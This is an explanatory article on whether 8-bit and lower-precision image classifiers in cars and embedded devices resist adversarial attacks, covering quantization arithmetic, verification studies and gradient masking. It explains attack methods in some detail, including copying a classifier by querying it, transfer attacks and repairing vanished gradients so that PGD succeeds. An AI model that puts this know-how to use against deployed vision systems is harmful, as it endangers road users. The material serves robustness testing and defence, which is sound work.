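# Adversarial robustness of quantized image classifiers in cars and other safety-critical embedded systems

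## Quantized image classifiers and why trust in them matters

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit 50". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Engineers usually train such a network in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, then convert its numbers to small integers, usually of 8 bits, before installing it in a car, a camera, a drone or a medical device. This conversion is called quantization. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters the image, or the scene in front of the camera, to cause a wrong one.

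Much of the evidence on adversarial robustness comes from full-precision models, which run in the same 32-bit floating point used to train them. Deployed products often run quantized versions, which use lower-precision numbers. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) gives the example of Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, a driving computer designed for 8-bit networks. Anyone who has to vouch for such a system needs to know whether the evidence still holds after the conversion.

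### From a stop sign to a braking decision

As a car approaches a junction, its front camera records a frame. Each pixel in the frame holds three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. In a common design, one network, the detector, finds objects in the frame and returns a rectangle around each. The software cuts out the rectangle around a road sign, shrinks it to a fixed size, say 32 by 32 pixels, and passes the resulting 3,072 numbers to a second network, the classifier, which only names what is in the cutout.

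Many systems merge detection and classification into one network that outputs rectangles and labels together, but the two tasks still fail in different ways. If the detector misses a sign, the classifier never receives a cutout of it. Even with a perfect cutout, the classifier can choose the wrong label. Researchers measure the two tasks separately, so results on cropped signs don't show whether the car would have found those signs.

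The numbers pass through the classifier's layers in sequence. A typical layer multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and replaces any negative result with zero. The layer's outputs, called activations, are the inputs to the next layer. The last layer produces one class score per class. If "stop sign" scores 9.1, "speed limit 30" 3.4 and "yield" 2.0, the label is "stop sign". Planning software then combines that label with the distance to the sign, the map and earlier frames, and the car begins to brake.

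Training sets the weights. A training program compares the scores with the correct label, expresses the mismatch as a single number, the loss, and computes how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. These rates of change are called gradients. The program changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The same calculation applied to the image's pixels shows which way to change each pixel to raise the loss, and the best-known attacks start from this gradient.

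### Why the chip computes in integers

At 100 km/h a car travels nearly a metre between two frames of a 30-frame-per-second camera, so its image classifier has to finish quickly, within the power and memory of a small chip. Almost all of the classifier's operations are multiplications and additions. Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues, who presented Tesla's driving computer at the Hot Chips conference in 2019, counted 99.7% of the operations in an example network as multiply-accumulates, which multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. According to Texas Instruments (2025), matrix multiplication and similar operations make up at least 98% of the operations in most convolutional networks, the usual type for vision.

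More efficient multiplication therefore makes nearly the whole network more efficient. In *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021) calculate that going from 32 to 8 bits cuts the memory for stored numbers by a factor of 4 and the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16. Energy use also falls, because most of the energy goes to multiply-accumulate operations and moving data between memory and processor.

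Tesla designed its chip around this saving. Each of its two accelerators has 32 megabytes of fast memory and a 96-by-96 grid of circuits that multiply 8-bit integers. A network with 20 million weights fits in that memory at 8 bits per weight, taking up 20 megabytes, but would need 80 megabytes at 32 bits. A separate unit can do 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, but Tesla quantizes its models to integers before sending them to customers, according to WikiChip Fuse's *Inside Tesla's Neural Processor In The FSD Chip*.

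Some accelerators require networks to use integers. Google's Edge TPU, a chip for small devices, runs only networks that are fully quantized to 8 bits and compiled for it (Coral, *TensorFlow models on the Edge TPU*). If a network contains an operation that the chip does not support, that operation and everything after it run much more slowly on the device's CPU. Networks must also be quantized and compiled before they can run on Arm's Ethos-U85 accelerator (Arm, 2025), whose compiler accepts 8-bit and 16-bit integer formats (Arm, *Ethos-u Vela*).

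*Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) also lists the NE16 and Qualcomm's Hexagon as quantized-only accelerators. The Hexagon entry looks doubtful today, since Qualcomm's *Quantization* documentation has a section on 16-bit floating-point support. Developers of automotive vision systems have more choice with Texas Instruments' TDA4x chips, for which the *TI TVM User's Guide* (2026) offers 8, 16 or 32 bits, with 8 as the default.

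### Quantizing three weights by hand

The standard scheme comes from Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, who developed it at Google for the TensorFlow Lite software. An integer $q$ stands for the real number

$$r = S\,(q - Z).$$

The scale $S$ is a positive number, the distance between neighbouring values on the integer grid. The zero-point $Z$ is the integer that stands for exactly 0. Zero needs an exact counterpart because networks routinely pad the borders of an image with zeros, and any error there would recur in every frame. Turned round, the formula gives the conversion:

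$$q = \mathrm{clamp}\big(\mathrm{round}(r/S) + Z;\; q_{\min},\, q_{\max}\big),$$

where "clamp" replaces anything outside the permitted range with the nearest limit. For signed 8-bit integers the limits are −128 and 127.

Developers usually set $Z = 0$ for weights, and a simple choice of scale maps the largest weight to 127. For the weights 0.635, −0.312 and 0.002, this gives $S = 0.635/127 = 0.005$.

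| Weight | Divided by 0.005 | Stored integer | Value it stands for | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.635 | 127 | 127 | 0.635 | 0 |
| −0.312 | −62.4 | −62 | −0.310 | +0.002 |
| 0.002 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.002 |

Rounding changes a weight by at most half a step, which is 0.0025 here. That is negligible for the first weight but enough to turn the third into zero. Numbers outside the range are clipped to the nearest end of it. At this scale, a weight of 0.9 would also become 127 and count as 0.635. A larger scale prevents clipping but increases rounding error, so the developer has to balance the two.

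Activations go through the same conversion, usually with a zero-point other than 0. Suppose the activations entering this layer are never negative. With $S = 0.01$ and $Z = -128$, the 256 available integers cover the range from 0 to 2.55, and activations of 1.00, 2.00 and 0.50 become −28, 72 and −78. The chip removes the zero-point and accumulates the products:

$$127 \times 100 \;-\; 62 \times 200 \;+\; 0 \times 50 \;=\; 300.$$

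Each unit of that total is worth 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005, so the total represents 0.015. Full-precision arithmetic gives 0.635 − 0.624 + 0.001 = 0.012. The integer result is a quarter too large because two big products nearly cancel, and the rounding errors are large relative to the small difference that remains.

The chip keeps the running total in a 32-bit register so that it does not overflow, then scales it down to 8 bits for the next layer. Jacob and colleagues do this scaling in integers too, with a multiplication and a bit shift. If the next layer's scale is 0.02, then 0.012 and 0.015 both round to 0.02, and the difference between them disappears.

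Current software keeps this design but gives each output channel of a layer its own weight scale. *Rescaling-Aware Training for Efficient Deployment of Deep Learning Models on Full-Integer Hardware* (2025) describes the common format as 8-bit weights with $Z = 0$, 8-bit activations with a zero-point, and 32-bit biases. In 2017, all the weights in a layer shared one scale. Jacob and colleagues found that the ranges of different channels could differ by more than a factor of 100, which left large relative errors in the channels with narrow ranges.

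Post-training quantization is one of two ways to arrive at the integers. It takes a trained network, runs some sample images through it to measure the range of its activations, and fixes the scales without retraining. Texas Instruments suggests using only 2 to 10 frames and warns that badly chosen ones reduce accuracy.

Quantization-aware training simulates rounding while the network learns. The training program rounds numbers when it computes an output but stores the weights in floating point so that small updates can accumulate. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which would stop learning, so the program treats that gradient as 1. This method is called the straight-through estimator (*A2Q*, 2023).

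Nagel and colleagues consider post-training quantization sufficient in most cases at 8 bits and find retraining more useful at lower bit widths. Coral recommends quantization-aware training for the Edge TPU even at 8 bits. Both judgements are based on accuracy on ordinary images.

### What an attacker may change and know

Write $f(x)$ for the label that a classifier assigns to an image $x$, and suppose that this label is correct. An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ such that

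$$f(x + \delta) \neq f(x) \quad\text{and}\quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every pixel value } i,$$

where $x + \delta$ is still a valid image. In words, it turns the original into an image that lies within epsilon of it and receives a different label. The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the perturbation budget. Researchers sometimes measure the change in other ways, for instance by how many pixels differ, but a cap on each pixel value is the most familiar version.

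A common budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker move each colour value by up to 8 steps, or about 3% of the full range. In a stop-sign pixel with red 180, green 30 and blue 40, red can then end anywhere from 172 to 188, green from 22 to 38 and blue from 32 to 48. Few people would notice the change. But each value has 17 possible settings and a 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, so the number of permitted images has 3,780 digits, too many for any test programme to try.

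Small changes to many pixel values can also add up to a large change in a class score. Suppose the score were a weighted sum of the 3,072 values, each scaled between 0 and 1, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Shifting every value by 8/255 in the harmful direction would change the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. Huckelberry and colleagues measured it for an 8-bit classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs of ten kinds of object. The classifier labelled 85.3% of ordinary images correctly, but only 38.0% of images perturbed within a budget of 8/255. A better attack might cause more errors, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on accuracy against the best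 possible attack.

The threat depends largely on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and gradients. For a quantized network, *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) also includes the scales and zero-points. The simplest white-box method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every pixel by the full perturbation budget in the direction the gradient indicates. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back within the budget after each one. Rounding can leave these methods without a usable gradient even when small changes to the image can still cause misclassification, which is called gradient masking.

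In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and observe the output. Costa and Pinto use this term only when the attacker sees just the final label, and call the attack gray-box when the attacker also sees the class probabilities.

An attacker who lacks the target's weights can use a transfer attack, building a perturbation on another model and using it against the target in the hope that the two share their mistakes. The full-precision version of the same network is an obvious choice for this other model, and Costa and Pinto tested it. An attacker without it can train a substitute. Huckelberry and colleagues assumed temporary access to a device, ran 50,000 images through the target classifier and trained a copy on the resulting labels. Their copies agreed with the originals on 82–84% of images, and the perturbations behind the 38.0% figure came from such a copy. Developers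 can unintentionally make such attacks easier by retraining public networks such as MobileNet, as Coral encourages them to do, because an attacker can download the same starting point.

All of these figures concern digital attacks, in which the attacker edits pixel values directly. On a real device, the attacker must intercept the image between the camera and the processor, which Huckelberry and colleagues assume is possible. A physical attack instead alters the scene, with a sticker or a printed pattern. The attacker then controls only part of the image, and distance, angle, daylight and the camera's processing all change what reaches the classifier. But the changes a sticker makes to pixel values are not limited to 8/255. It can be solid black on white, and it keeps working for as long as it stays in place. Huckelberry and colleagues give the examples of a sticker on a number plate that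 hides a car from a parking-fee camera and a clothing pattern that defeats person detection. Both target detection rather than classification. Costa and Pinto limited their study to digital attacks, which they say dominate the literature. Robust accuracy at 8/255, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier resists stickers.

### The problem of trust

A developer may attack the full-precision stop-sign classifier in every way described above and be satisfied with the result, but the car runs a different program, changed first by rounding and then by a compiler. Even a mathematical proof about the full-precision model gives no formal guarantee for the integer version. Henzinger and colleagues treat a network as a formula whose meaning depends on the arithmetic used to evaluate it, so a property can hold under one kind of arithmetic and fail under another. They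 cite earlier work by Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, who built a small network that met or broke a requirement depending on the numerical precision, and who saw the same discrepancy in networks found in practice.

A model's output on a chip can differ from the original model's output, so Texas Instruments strongly recommends running the original on a PC and saving its output for comparison. This check is sensible, but it covers only the images that developers choose to compare.

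High test accuracy does not show that a quantized classifier can withstand attack. Coral tells developers that quantization does not significantly affect accuracy, and for 8-bit networks that is usually right. But accuracy is an average over images that nobody has tampered with, while an attacker looks for images that the model gets wrong. Two models that each score 95% on 10,000 images both make 500 mistakes, but not necessarily on the same images. Accuracy also does not measure how small a change would make a model misclassify the other 9,500. The CIFAR-10 classifier whose accuracy fell from 85.3% to 38.0% under attack would still have passed an ordinary accuracy test.

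A flaw found after sale may also take a long time to fix. Huckelberry and colleagues note that firmware updates are difficult or impossible for many embedded devices, a class that includes smart doorbells, parking monitors and industrial sensors. Cars that receive software over the air are easier to update, but old hardware can delay new versions. According to Electrek's *Tesla starts FSD v14 'Lite' rollout to HW3 cars* (2026), roughly 4 million Teslas with the older Hardware 3 computer had been frozen on version 12.6 of the driving software since early 2025. That computer has about one-eighth of the memory bandwidth of its successor, so Tesla had to produce a reduced version of the newer software to fit it. ArenaEV's *Tesla delivers FSD v14 Lite to legacy H3 EVs* (2026) dates the announcement of that release to 29 June 2026, and early-access drivers received it first. Neither outlet reports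 that Tesla withheld a security fix in the meantime, but the networks in those cars had by then been in use for well over a year.

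## How rounding absorbs or enlarges a perturbation

A quantized classifier rounds its activations at each layer, and an attacker's change to an image can affect the label only through those activations. Rounding can erase a small change in an activation or enlarge it, depending on where the activation lay relative to the rounding thresholds before the attack.

### Two shifts of the same size

Suppose a layer rounds its activations to the nearest 0.1. An attack raises one activation from 0.36 to 0.40. Both values round to 0.4, so the next layer receives the same number with or without the attack. The attack also raises another activation by 0.04, from 0.42 to 0.46. This moves the rounded value from 0.4 to 0.5, a change of 0.1, which is two and a half times the original shift.

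If the next layer multiplies each of these activations by a weight of 2, the results are:

| Activation before and after the attack | Next layer in full precision | Next layer when quantized |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 → 0.40 | 0.72 → 0.80 (change of 0.08) | 0.8 → 0.8 (no change) |
| 0.42 → 0.46 | 0.84 → 0.92 (change of 0.08) | 0.8 → 1.0 (change of 0.2) |

Suppose the output in the bottom row is the score of a wrong class, and the right class scores 0.95. The full-precision model still labels the image correctly after the attack, because 0.92 is below 0.95, but the quantized classifier mislabels it.

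Rounding does not reduce a perturbation on average. If activations were spread evenly between grid points 0.1 apart, a shift of 0.04 would push 40% of them over a rounding boundary. Those activations would change by 0.1 and the rest would not change, so the average change would still be 0.04, but concentrated in fewer activations.

Rounding absorbs or enlarges a perturbation less as the grid becomes finer. With a step of 0.01, a shift of 0.044 becomes either 0.04 or 0.05. An 8-bit grid divides an activation's range into 255 steps and a 4-bit grid divides it into 15, so rounding distorts a perturbation far more at 4 bits.

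Rounding usually alters a perturbation inside the network rather than at the input. Camera pixels are already 8-bit integers, so a digital perturbation reaches the first layer intact as long as the classifier's input grid matches the camera's.

### Growth from layer to layer

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, measured both effects in a trained network. They attacked 128 CIFAR-10 images with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and measured the gap between clean and attacked activations after the first layer, with and without rounding to 3 bits. Rounding narrowed the gap for small budgets and widened it for budgets above about 3/255.

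However, a small perturbation can grow as it passes through the network. In a quantized VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, the relative gap between clean and attacked activations grew from layer to layer, and faster with fewer bits. A change that rounding would have absorbed in the first layer can therefore be large enough for rounding to amplify several layers later.

To limit this growth, Lin and colleagues constrained how far each layer can stretch a change. The measure is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the smallest number $k$ for which

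$$\lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2) \rVert \le k\, \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert$$

holds for every pair of inputs. Multiplying by 2, as in the example above, has a Lipschitz constant of 2. The constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants, so twenty layers with a constant of 1.2 could stretch a change up to 38-fold. Twenty layers with a constant of 1 could not stretch it at all.

Computing these constants at every training step would take too long, so the training program adds a penalty to the loss instead:

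$$\frac{\beta}{2} \sum_l \lVert W_l^{T} W_l - I \rVert^2 .$$

Here $W_l$ is the weight matrix of layer $l$, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when a layer preserves the length of its inputs. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 of a Wide ResNet, a larger convolutional network, with and without the penalty. The attack is the single-step FGSM with a budget of 8/255.

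| Bits per activation | Ordinary images | Attacked images | Ordinary images, with penalty | Attacked images, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% | 95.9% | 49.1% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% | 95.8% | 51.8% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 19.0% | 95.8% | 49.8% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% | 95.6% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 8.5% | 95.6% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 42.0% | 9.0% | 95.8% | 51.3% |

Without the penalty, quantizing to 5 bits lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on ordinary images and 9.1 points on attacked ones. VGG-16 lost 25.3 points under attack at the same bit width. The trend was the same when Lin and colleagues built the attacks on a separately trained network, so it was not an artifact of the quantized network's own gradients.

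The penalty raised the full-precision model's robust accuracy by almost 10 points. Rounding then made the quantized versions slightly more robust than that model, by at most 2.7 points.

But FGSM is a weak attack. Under the multi-step PGD attack with the same budget, the network with the penalty classified only 4% of images correctly, compared with 1% for the ordinary full-precision network. On PGD images transferred from another network, it classified 50% correctly, compared with 64% for the ordinary network. Robust accuracy under direct PGD reached 50% only when Lin and colleagues combined the penalty with training on attacked images. Limiting how much each layer stretches a perturbation reduces amplification by rounding, but it is a poor defence by itself.

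Rounding the weights also introduces error. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) applies the same measure, the Lipschitz constant, to the difference between a layer's original and rounded weights. This constant limits how much error the rounded weights can add at that layer, and later layers can amplify that error.

### Why more bits can make one image less safe

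Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner showed in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2020) that robustness on a single image does not necessarily improve with every extra bit, although the results above suggest that it should.

A simple example is the number 5/16, which rounds to 1/2 with one binary digit after the point, 1/4 with two, and 3/8 with three. The rounded value falls and then rises as digits are added, and a class score built from such values can do the same.

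They turned this into a small network with two classes, here A and B. The score of B is the input. The score of A comes from a chain of calculations that starts at 1/2 and ignores the input. After each multiplication, the network cuts off any binary digits that do not fit.

| Fractional bits | Start | Times 3/2 | 1 minus the result | Times 3/2 | Times 8: score of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 |
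| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3 |
| Exact arithmetic | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3 |

The right class for an input of 3/2 is A. If an attacker can change the input by up to 1, the score of B can reach 5/2, which is higher than A's score when that score is 2 but not when it is 3 or 4. The network is therefore robust with one fractional bit, vulnerable with two, and robust again with three.

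The pattern reverses for an input of 9/2, where B is the right class and the attacker may change the input by up to 2. The score of B can fall to 5/2, which is still above 2 but below 3 and 4, so only the two-bit version is robust. The two vulnerable versions do not share all their weaknesses, since the one-bit version misclassifies an input lowered to 7/2 and the three-bit version does not.

No engineer would deploy this network. It proves that such reversals can happen but doesn't show how often they happen in a trained classifier.

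### How often the verdict changed for handwritten digits

Giacobbe and colleagues trained a classifier on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network had 890 neurons, with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32, and 10 outputs. They quantized the trained network to 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 bits without retraining it, and kept the input at 8 bits throughout.

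For each version, the researchers used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical constraints, to check whether any permitted change to each of 300 test images would produce a wrong label. The attacker could change each pixel by 1 step of the input grid in the first 200 images and by 2 steps in the other 100. Unlike an ordinary attack, the solver either finds a perturbation that works or proves that none exists.

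Reaching this certainty could take up to 16 hours per query, and the median time rose from 18 minutes at 6 bits to almost 9 hours at 10 bits. A separate verifier analysed the original network in exact arithmetic. At least one method timed out on 56 images, which left 244 for comparison.

| Version | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust only before quantization | Robust only after quantization |
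|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 bits | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 bits | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 bits | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 bits | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Original network | 94.7% | 91.4% | – | – |

Average robust accuracy never fell as the number of bits rose, but the erratic behaviour of the small network did appear in individual images. Some were robust at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10, while others were vulnerable at 7 bits and robust at 8.

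Most of the 25% at 6 bits comes from errors the network makes without any attack, which an ordinary accuracy test would have caught. The 6-bit network misread 26.6% of the unattacked images, and the original network was robust on all but 8.6% of the images, so these errors must account for at least 18 of the 25 percentage points.

The 8-bit results matter more for real products. Verifying the original network gave the wrong verdict for 8 of 244 images (3.3%), and 7 of those errors were in the dangerous direction. At 10 bits, 2 images still had the wrong verdict, one in each direction.

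The same group also tested a network that predicts students' mathematics marks. The solver computed the largest difference in predicted marks that changing only a student's gender could cause. This difference fell from 22 points at 6 bits to 15 at 9 and 10 bits, while the average error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points, so the average again did not show how precision affected the worst case.

*Relative Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Duncan, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2020) reports more reassuring results for 8-bit quantization. The researchers used a verification tool to find images on which a full-precision network was robust, and ran the tool's perturbed versions of those images through the quantized network. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the quantized network was also robust in this test on between 98.6% and 99.7% of the images. These percentages are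 best read as upper limits, because the tool chose the perturbed images by analysing the full-precision network, not the quantized one.

### Whether an attack carries over

*Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) studies how well attacks transfer between different precisions, at 1 to 4 bits, using CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers.

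Quantization gave the networks little protection against direct attacks. On CIFAR-10, the strongest gradient-based attack left the 2-, 3- and 4-bit networks with 5–9% accuracy, compared with 3% for the full-precision model. Attacks transferred from one network to another were much less effective. Only 31% of the FGSM images that fooled the full-precision model also fooled all four quantized networks. When the 1-bit network was the source, 9% fooled all the others.

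Bernhard and colleagues offer two explanations. The first, which they call the quantization value shift, is that rounding absorbs the attack by mapping the clean and attacked values to the same integer. The second is that the gradients of networks with different bit widths point in different directions. The cosine similarity between these gradients was close to 0, which means they were nearly at right angles (1 would mean the same direction). Following one network's gradient therefore gives an attack almost no useful direction against another.

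Their experiment cannot isolate the effect of rounding because they trained a separate network for each bit width, and separately trained networks differ in more than precision. An attacker is in a stronger position if the developer quantized the network without retraining it and the attacker has the full-precision version.

The evidence at 8 bits is mixed. Whether an attack still works after quantization seems to depend on how far it goes past the boundary between two classes, because a slight shift of the boundary is enough to undo an attack that only just succeeds. On CIFAR-10, Duncan and colleagues found that as few as 52% of subtle perturbations carried over to the quantized network, compared with as many as 90% of those that changed pixels sharply. In the digit experiment, 80% to 94% of the attacks found on the original network also worked on its quantized versions.

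Huckelberry and colleagues, whose copied classifier the previous section described, used the full budget of 8/255 and found almost no difference between the two precisions. The table shows accuracy after attacks built on such copies. Visual Wake Words is a set of photographs in which the classifier must decide whether a person is present.

| Images and attack | 8-bit classifier | Full-precision model |
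|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 38.0% | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 50.0% | 51.1% |
| Visual Wake Words, PGD | 75.7% | 74.4% |
| Visual Wake Words, FGSM | 73.4% | 75.5% |

The small differences on Visual Wake Words have been attributed to randomness in the attacks. A developer should therefore not count on 8-bit rounding to stop a perturbation built using another model.

### Why studies disagree about the number of bits

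Published results conflict on whether using fewer bits helps or harms robustness. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2024) compared versions of ResNet20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and attributed much of this conflict to differences in training.

Fewer bits helped against a weak attack with a budget of 1/255. Rounding activations to 2 bits raised accuracy under attack by 33 percentage points, while rounding only the weights raised it by 7. This fits Lin and colleagues' measurements, in which rounding absorbed small changes, although some of the gain may come from attacks that failed because they had no usable gradient.

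At a perturbation size of 8/255, ordinarily trained networks scored essentially zero at every precision, so rounding had no robustness left to reduce. A network trained to resist attacks scored 46.4% in full precision, and quantizing it without retraining gave 46.6% at 8 bits, 47.7% at 6 and 47.8% at 4. Its robustness rose slightly as the number of bits fell, although Li and colleagues write that robustness decreases in this setting. Retraining the same network on clean images removed almost all of its robustness, even at 32 bits, so a change in training can affect robustness far more than rounding does.

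Measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern natural disturbances, such as blur or unusual image styles, and electrical noise. Nobody chooses these to cause an error, so they are indirect evidence about attacks. They do show the same dependence on details:

- *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) covers vision transformers, a newer type of image network, on corrupted photographs. With one quantization method, accuracy was 54.8% at 6 bits and 53.9% at 8. With another it was 47.7% and 54.4%. At 4 bits the two methods gave 47.3% and 18.9%.
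- *Recti-Q* (2026) describes 4-bit models that looked unharmed on standard test images. One of them lost 4 percentage points of accuracy on sketches.
- *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) compares tolerance to random noise in the computation itself. Of two networks tested at both widths, one tolerated more noise at 4 bits and the other at 8.

"A 4-bit classifier" is thus too vague a description to support any prediction about robustness. The quantization method and the network matter as well.

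### What the full-precision model can predict

The full-precision model's average robust accuracy is a good estimate of that of an 8-bit classifier quantized without retraining. The two differed by 2.5 points in the digit experiment and by about 0.2 points in the robustly trained network of Li and colleagues. These tests used small networks and small images, and none included traffic signs. The estimate is not dependable below about 6 bits or after retraining.

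For a particular image, robustness in full precision guarantees robustness after quantization only when the right class leads by a wide margin. Let $\eta$ be the most that quantization can change any class score, for any image the attacker is allowed to produce. If the right class leads every other class by more than $2\eta$ on all those images in full precision, the quantized classifier must give the same label. For example, if the stop-sign class always leads by at least 3 points and quantization never changes a score by more than 1.4, the label stays correct because $2\eta$ is at most 2.8.

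Finding $\eta$ is the hard part. The largest difference a developer records on sample images is only a lower bound on $\eta$, because another permitted image may push more activations over their rounding boundaries at once.

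## Why quantized classifiers can look more robust than they are

Measured robustness depends on the attack as well as the classifier, and rounding severely weakens many attacks without removing the images that the classifier gets wrong. Several studies found that 8-bit or even 1-bit classifiers resisted attacks that defeat their full-precision versions. Most of that advantage disappeared when researchers used attacks suited to quantized networks.

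### How a staircase stops an attack

In a simple example, a classifier has two classes and a single input, currently 0.42, which the attacker may change by up to 0.05. The right class always scores 0.45. In full precision, the wrong class's score equals the input, so its slope is 1 everywhere. PGD follows this slope and raises the input to 0.47, where the wrong class scores higher than the right one.

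Rounding the wrong class's score to the nearest 0.1 makes it 0.4 for every input between 0.35 and 0.45, after which it jumps to 0.5. The score's graph is now a staircase, with zero slope on each step and no defined slope at the jumps. At 0.42, the zero slope gives PGD no direction to move in, so it will still be at 0.42 after a thousand steps. A tester would record this input as robust, even though an input of 0.47 still produces the wrong label, as it did before rounding.

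An attacker who cannot compute gradients can estimate the slope of a score $s$ from two nearby inputs:

$$\frac{s(x+h) - s(x-h)}{2h}.$$

On a staircase, this estimate is usually zero or far too large. With $h = 0.01$, it is 0 at an input of 0.42. At 0.445 it is (0.5 − 0.4)/0.02 = 5, five times the slope of the original function.

Costa and Pinto estimated gradients this way for a CIFAR-10 classifier at three precisions. On average, 70.2% of the gradient entries were zero at full precision, 72.7% at 16 bits and 88.2% at 8 bits. An attack on the 8-bit version therefore had a nonzero gradient for about 12% of pixel values, compared with about 30% at full precision.

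Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how badly gradient masking can mislead researchers. They examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on making gradients unusable. They defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the limits that each defence's paper set for the attacker.

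One method for handling rounding and similar operations computes the network's output exactly but computes the gradient through a smooth approximation. The simplest version is the straight-through estimator, which quantization-aware training commonly uses, so a developer who can run that training already has a gradient that works for testing the quantized network.

Costa and Pinto did not run gradient-based attacks directly on their quantized classifiers because they could not compute exact gradients for the classifiers' integer format. Huckelberry and colleagues describe the same obstacle. But an attack can work with an approximate gradient if it points in a harmful direction often enough.

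Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of masking:

- A single-step attack does better than a multi-step one.
- An attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still leaves some images correctly classified.
- Random changes fool the classifier where a gradient-based attack with the same budget does not.
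- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

### Vanishing gradients in 1-bit networks

In *Improved Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2022) studied the extreme case of quantization, in which weights can only be −1 or 1. They attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers using PGD with a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, so they also tried 20 starting points per image. The last column gives the accuracy after they repaired the gradient.

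| Network | Ordinary images | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 20 starts | PGD, repaired gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, 1-bit weights | 93.2% | 27.0% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, 1-bit weights and activations | 87.7% | 8.6% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16, full precision | 93.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16, 1-bit weights | 91.5% | 47.3% | 38.5% | 0.0% |
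| VGG-16, 1-bit weights and activations | 89.7% | 78.0% | 59.3% | 0.0% |

Before the repair, the last of these networks scored 78.0%, which made it look much more robust than a full-precision ResNet-18 that Gupta and Ajanthan had trained to resist attacks, which scored 48.7%.

The 1-bit ResNet-18 showed two of the warning signs. Extra steps did not strengthen the attack, and images made on the full-precision version fooled the 1-bit network more often than images made on the 1-bit network itself. Raising the attack budget had no unusual effect.

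A staircase cannot explain the networks with 1-bit weights only, because their activations still vary smoothly. Gupta and Ajanthan traced the problem to gradients that vanish. To compute the loss, a program first converts the class scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss $\ell$ with respect to the image $x$ is then a product:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x} = (p - y)^{T} J.$$

Here $p$ holds the probabilities, $y$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and $J$ contains the rate at which each class score changes with each pixel value. If the classifier is so confident that $p$ equals $y$, the gradient is zero however sensitive the scores are to the pixels.

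Suppose "stop sign" scores 240 and the next-highest class scores 120. The second class's probability is about $10^{-52}$, which is too small for the 32-bit format to hold. The computer stores 0 for that class and 1 for "stop sign", so the gradient becomes zero for every pixel.

The repair is to multiply all the scores by one small positive number before converting them to probabilities. For example, dividing by 30 turns scores of 240 and 120 into 8 and 4. "Stop sign" still has the highest score, so the classifier's answers do not change, but the second class now has a probability of 1.8% and the gradient is usable again. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so its improvement after the rescaling means that some entries had been exactly zero.

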